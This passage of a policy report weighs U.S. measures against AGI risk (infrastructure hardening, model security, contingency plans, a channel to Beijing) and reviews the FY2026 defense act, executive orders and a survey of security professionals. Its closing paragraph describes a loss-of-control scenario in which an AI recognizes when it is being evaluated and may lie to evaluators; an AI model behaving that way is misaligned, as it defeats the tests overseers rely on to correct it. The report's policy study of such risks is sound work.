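| Hardening infrastructure | Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, Rideout, Mazarr | Large and continuing expense |
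| Securing models | "The New '90s", Chessen and Martell's Apollo-style program, Wasil and colleagues | Slower research and less outside scrutiny |
| Preparing contingency plans | Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, CNAS's 2025 report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota, Wasil and colleagues | Officials' time, and plans that go out of date |
| Setting up a channel to Beijing | Robot Insurgency, CNAS's 2026 report | Either side could use it to deceive the other |

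Wasil and colleagues also want a fast way to warn other countries of an AI emergency, though they don't single out China.

This agreement is more convincing where it extends beyond RAND. But some measures recur partly because their names are broad, and officials who agree on a name may disagree about what it should involve. "Tracking capabilities", for example, could mean counting chips in satellite photographs, placing inspectors in American companies or recruiting a spy in a Chinese one.

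### Which measures are truly no-regret

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six model strategies and ends with several "no-regret steps" that could serve as a foundation for any of them. A fair test of such a step is whether officials would still pay full price for it if AGI never arrived.

Contingency plans come closest to holding in every scenario. A few dozen people can write and rehearse one for a tiny fraction of the price of a data center, and much of a plan for a rogue AI would also help in an ordinary cyberattack. Wasil and colleagues want each plan to state which events would activate it and to be tested in regular drills. The main danger is that officials will trust an old plan in a crisis it doesn't fit.

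A communication channel with Beijing is also inexpensive. It would be most valuable after an accident, but it could help in an ordinary military crisis too.

Hardening infrastructure helps in every scenario but may not always be worth its cost. Suppose a program to protect the power grid costs $5 billion a year. It prevents expected losses of $12 billion a year if AGI makes attacks much easier, $6 billion if AI progress is slower, and $3 billion if attackers hardly use AI. In the last case, the program costs $2 billion a year more than it saves. Repairing known software flaws is probably worth the cost in every scenario, while building a duplicate set of large transformers might not be.

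Securing models helps preserve a lead and keeps dangerous systems away from criminals. Basic protections, such as limiting who can copy a model, are probably worthwhile in any future. Stricter measures, such as cutting researchers off from outside networks, slow research and can make it harder for outside experts to find faults in a model.

Better attribution would help after almost any cyberattack, with or without AGI. It is safest for analysts to report how confident they are, since a president who expects a clear answer may act on a poorly supported one.

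Tracking capabilities is close to a no-regret option when the government tests American models with the companies' cooperation. Watching Chinese chip purchases carries some risk, but governments already do similar monitoring. Stealing a Chinese model is not close to a no-regret option, although CNAS's 2026 report advises Washington to prepare for it and some Cyber Surprise players wanted to try it.

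A successful theft could be very valuable, but only if the first country to reach AGI would otherwise keep its lead. If followers can catch up anyway, the United States would risk retaliation for something it could soon build itself. If the model is hard to control, the theft would give a second copy to people who understand it less well than its developers do.

### What Washington has adopted

Congress turned part of this list into law in December 2025. Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 required the secretary of defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead the committee, which must meet at least every three months.

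The committee's duties include forecasting technologies that could lead to AGI, assessing whether adversaries are pursuing it and developing defenses against their use of it. The committee must also write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists and consider how people could override such systems. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part, which should show how much work the committee has done.

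Senator Mike Rounds chaired the subcommittee that heard testimony from RAND's Mitre in March 2025. Four months later, he proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in a bill. The timing does not prove that the testimony led to the bill. The final act dropped AGI from the committee's name and, as Lawfare notes, does not define the term.

The 13 officials the act names to the committee all work in the Pentagon, so the committee cannot open a channel to Beijing or order a power company to repair its software. Its authority also expires at the end of 2027, possibly before the systems it is supposed to plan for exist.

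Other parts of the act concern securing and tracking models. Lawfare reports that the National Security Agency must write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. Such guidance does not bind companies, but the act also sets physical and cybersecurity requirements for AI systems that the Pentagon buys, according to the Institute for Law & AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) describes a Pentagon team that must assess the department's major AI systems by 2028.

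Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarking of frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists supports the order's goals but objects that it has no established criteria for choosing "trusted partners". The channel to China for AI incidents, announced in September 2026, covers another item in the table. None of these steps funds the hardening of civilian infrastructure, which is probably the most expensive measure.

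The Pentagon has also had trouble staffing AI oversight, which would serve as a hedge. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, examined the problem. In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" but said the mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

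In September 2026, the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" alongside its voluntary accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Securing and testing models will therefore continue to depend heavily on what companies agree to do.

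Many security professionals seem to want more caution. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology. The survey compared the risk of catastrophe that respondents expected from AI with the risk they would accept, an idea borrowed from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to weigh the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. For a majority of respondents, the risk they expected from AI had already reached or passed their limit.

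The survey's respondents would not prioritize developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. They considered slow response the biggest gap in defending against AI threats and agreed that the government lacks an independent ability to test AI. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey, and just over 100 respondents cannot represent the whole profession. But their concerns about speed and testing match what players asked for in RAND's exercises.

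The respondents also disagreed about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. If it weren't, a plan that starts only once officials have confirmed a loss of control could start too late. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, the AI can recognize when it is being evaluated, and evaluators don't believe they could tell whether it was lying. A plan could instead take effect when evaluators report that they can no longer trust their tests.
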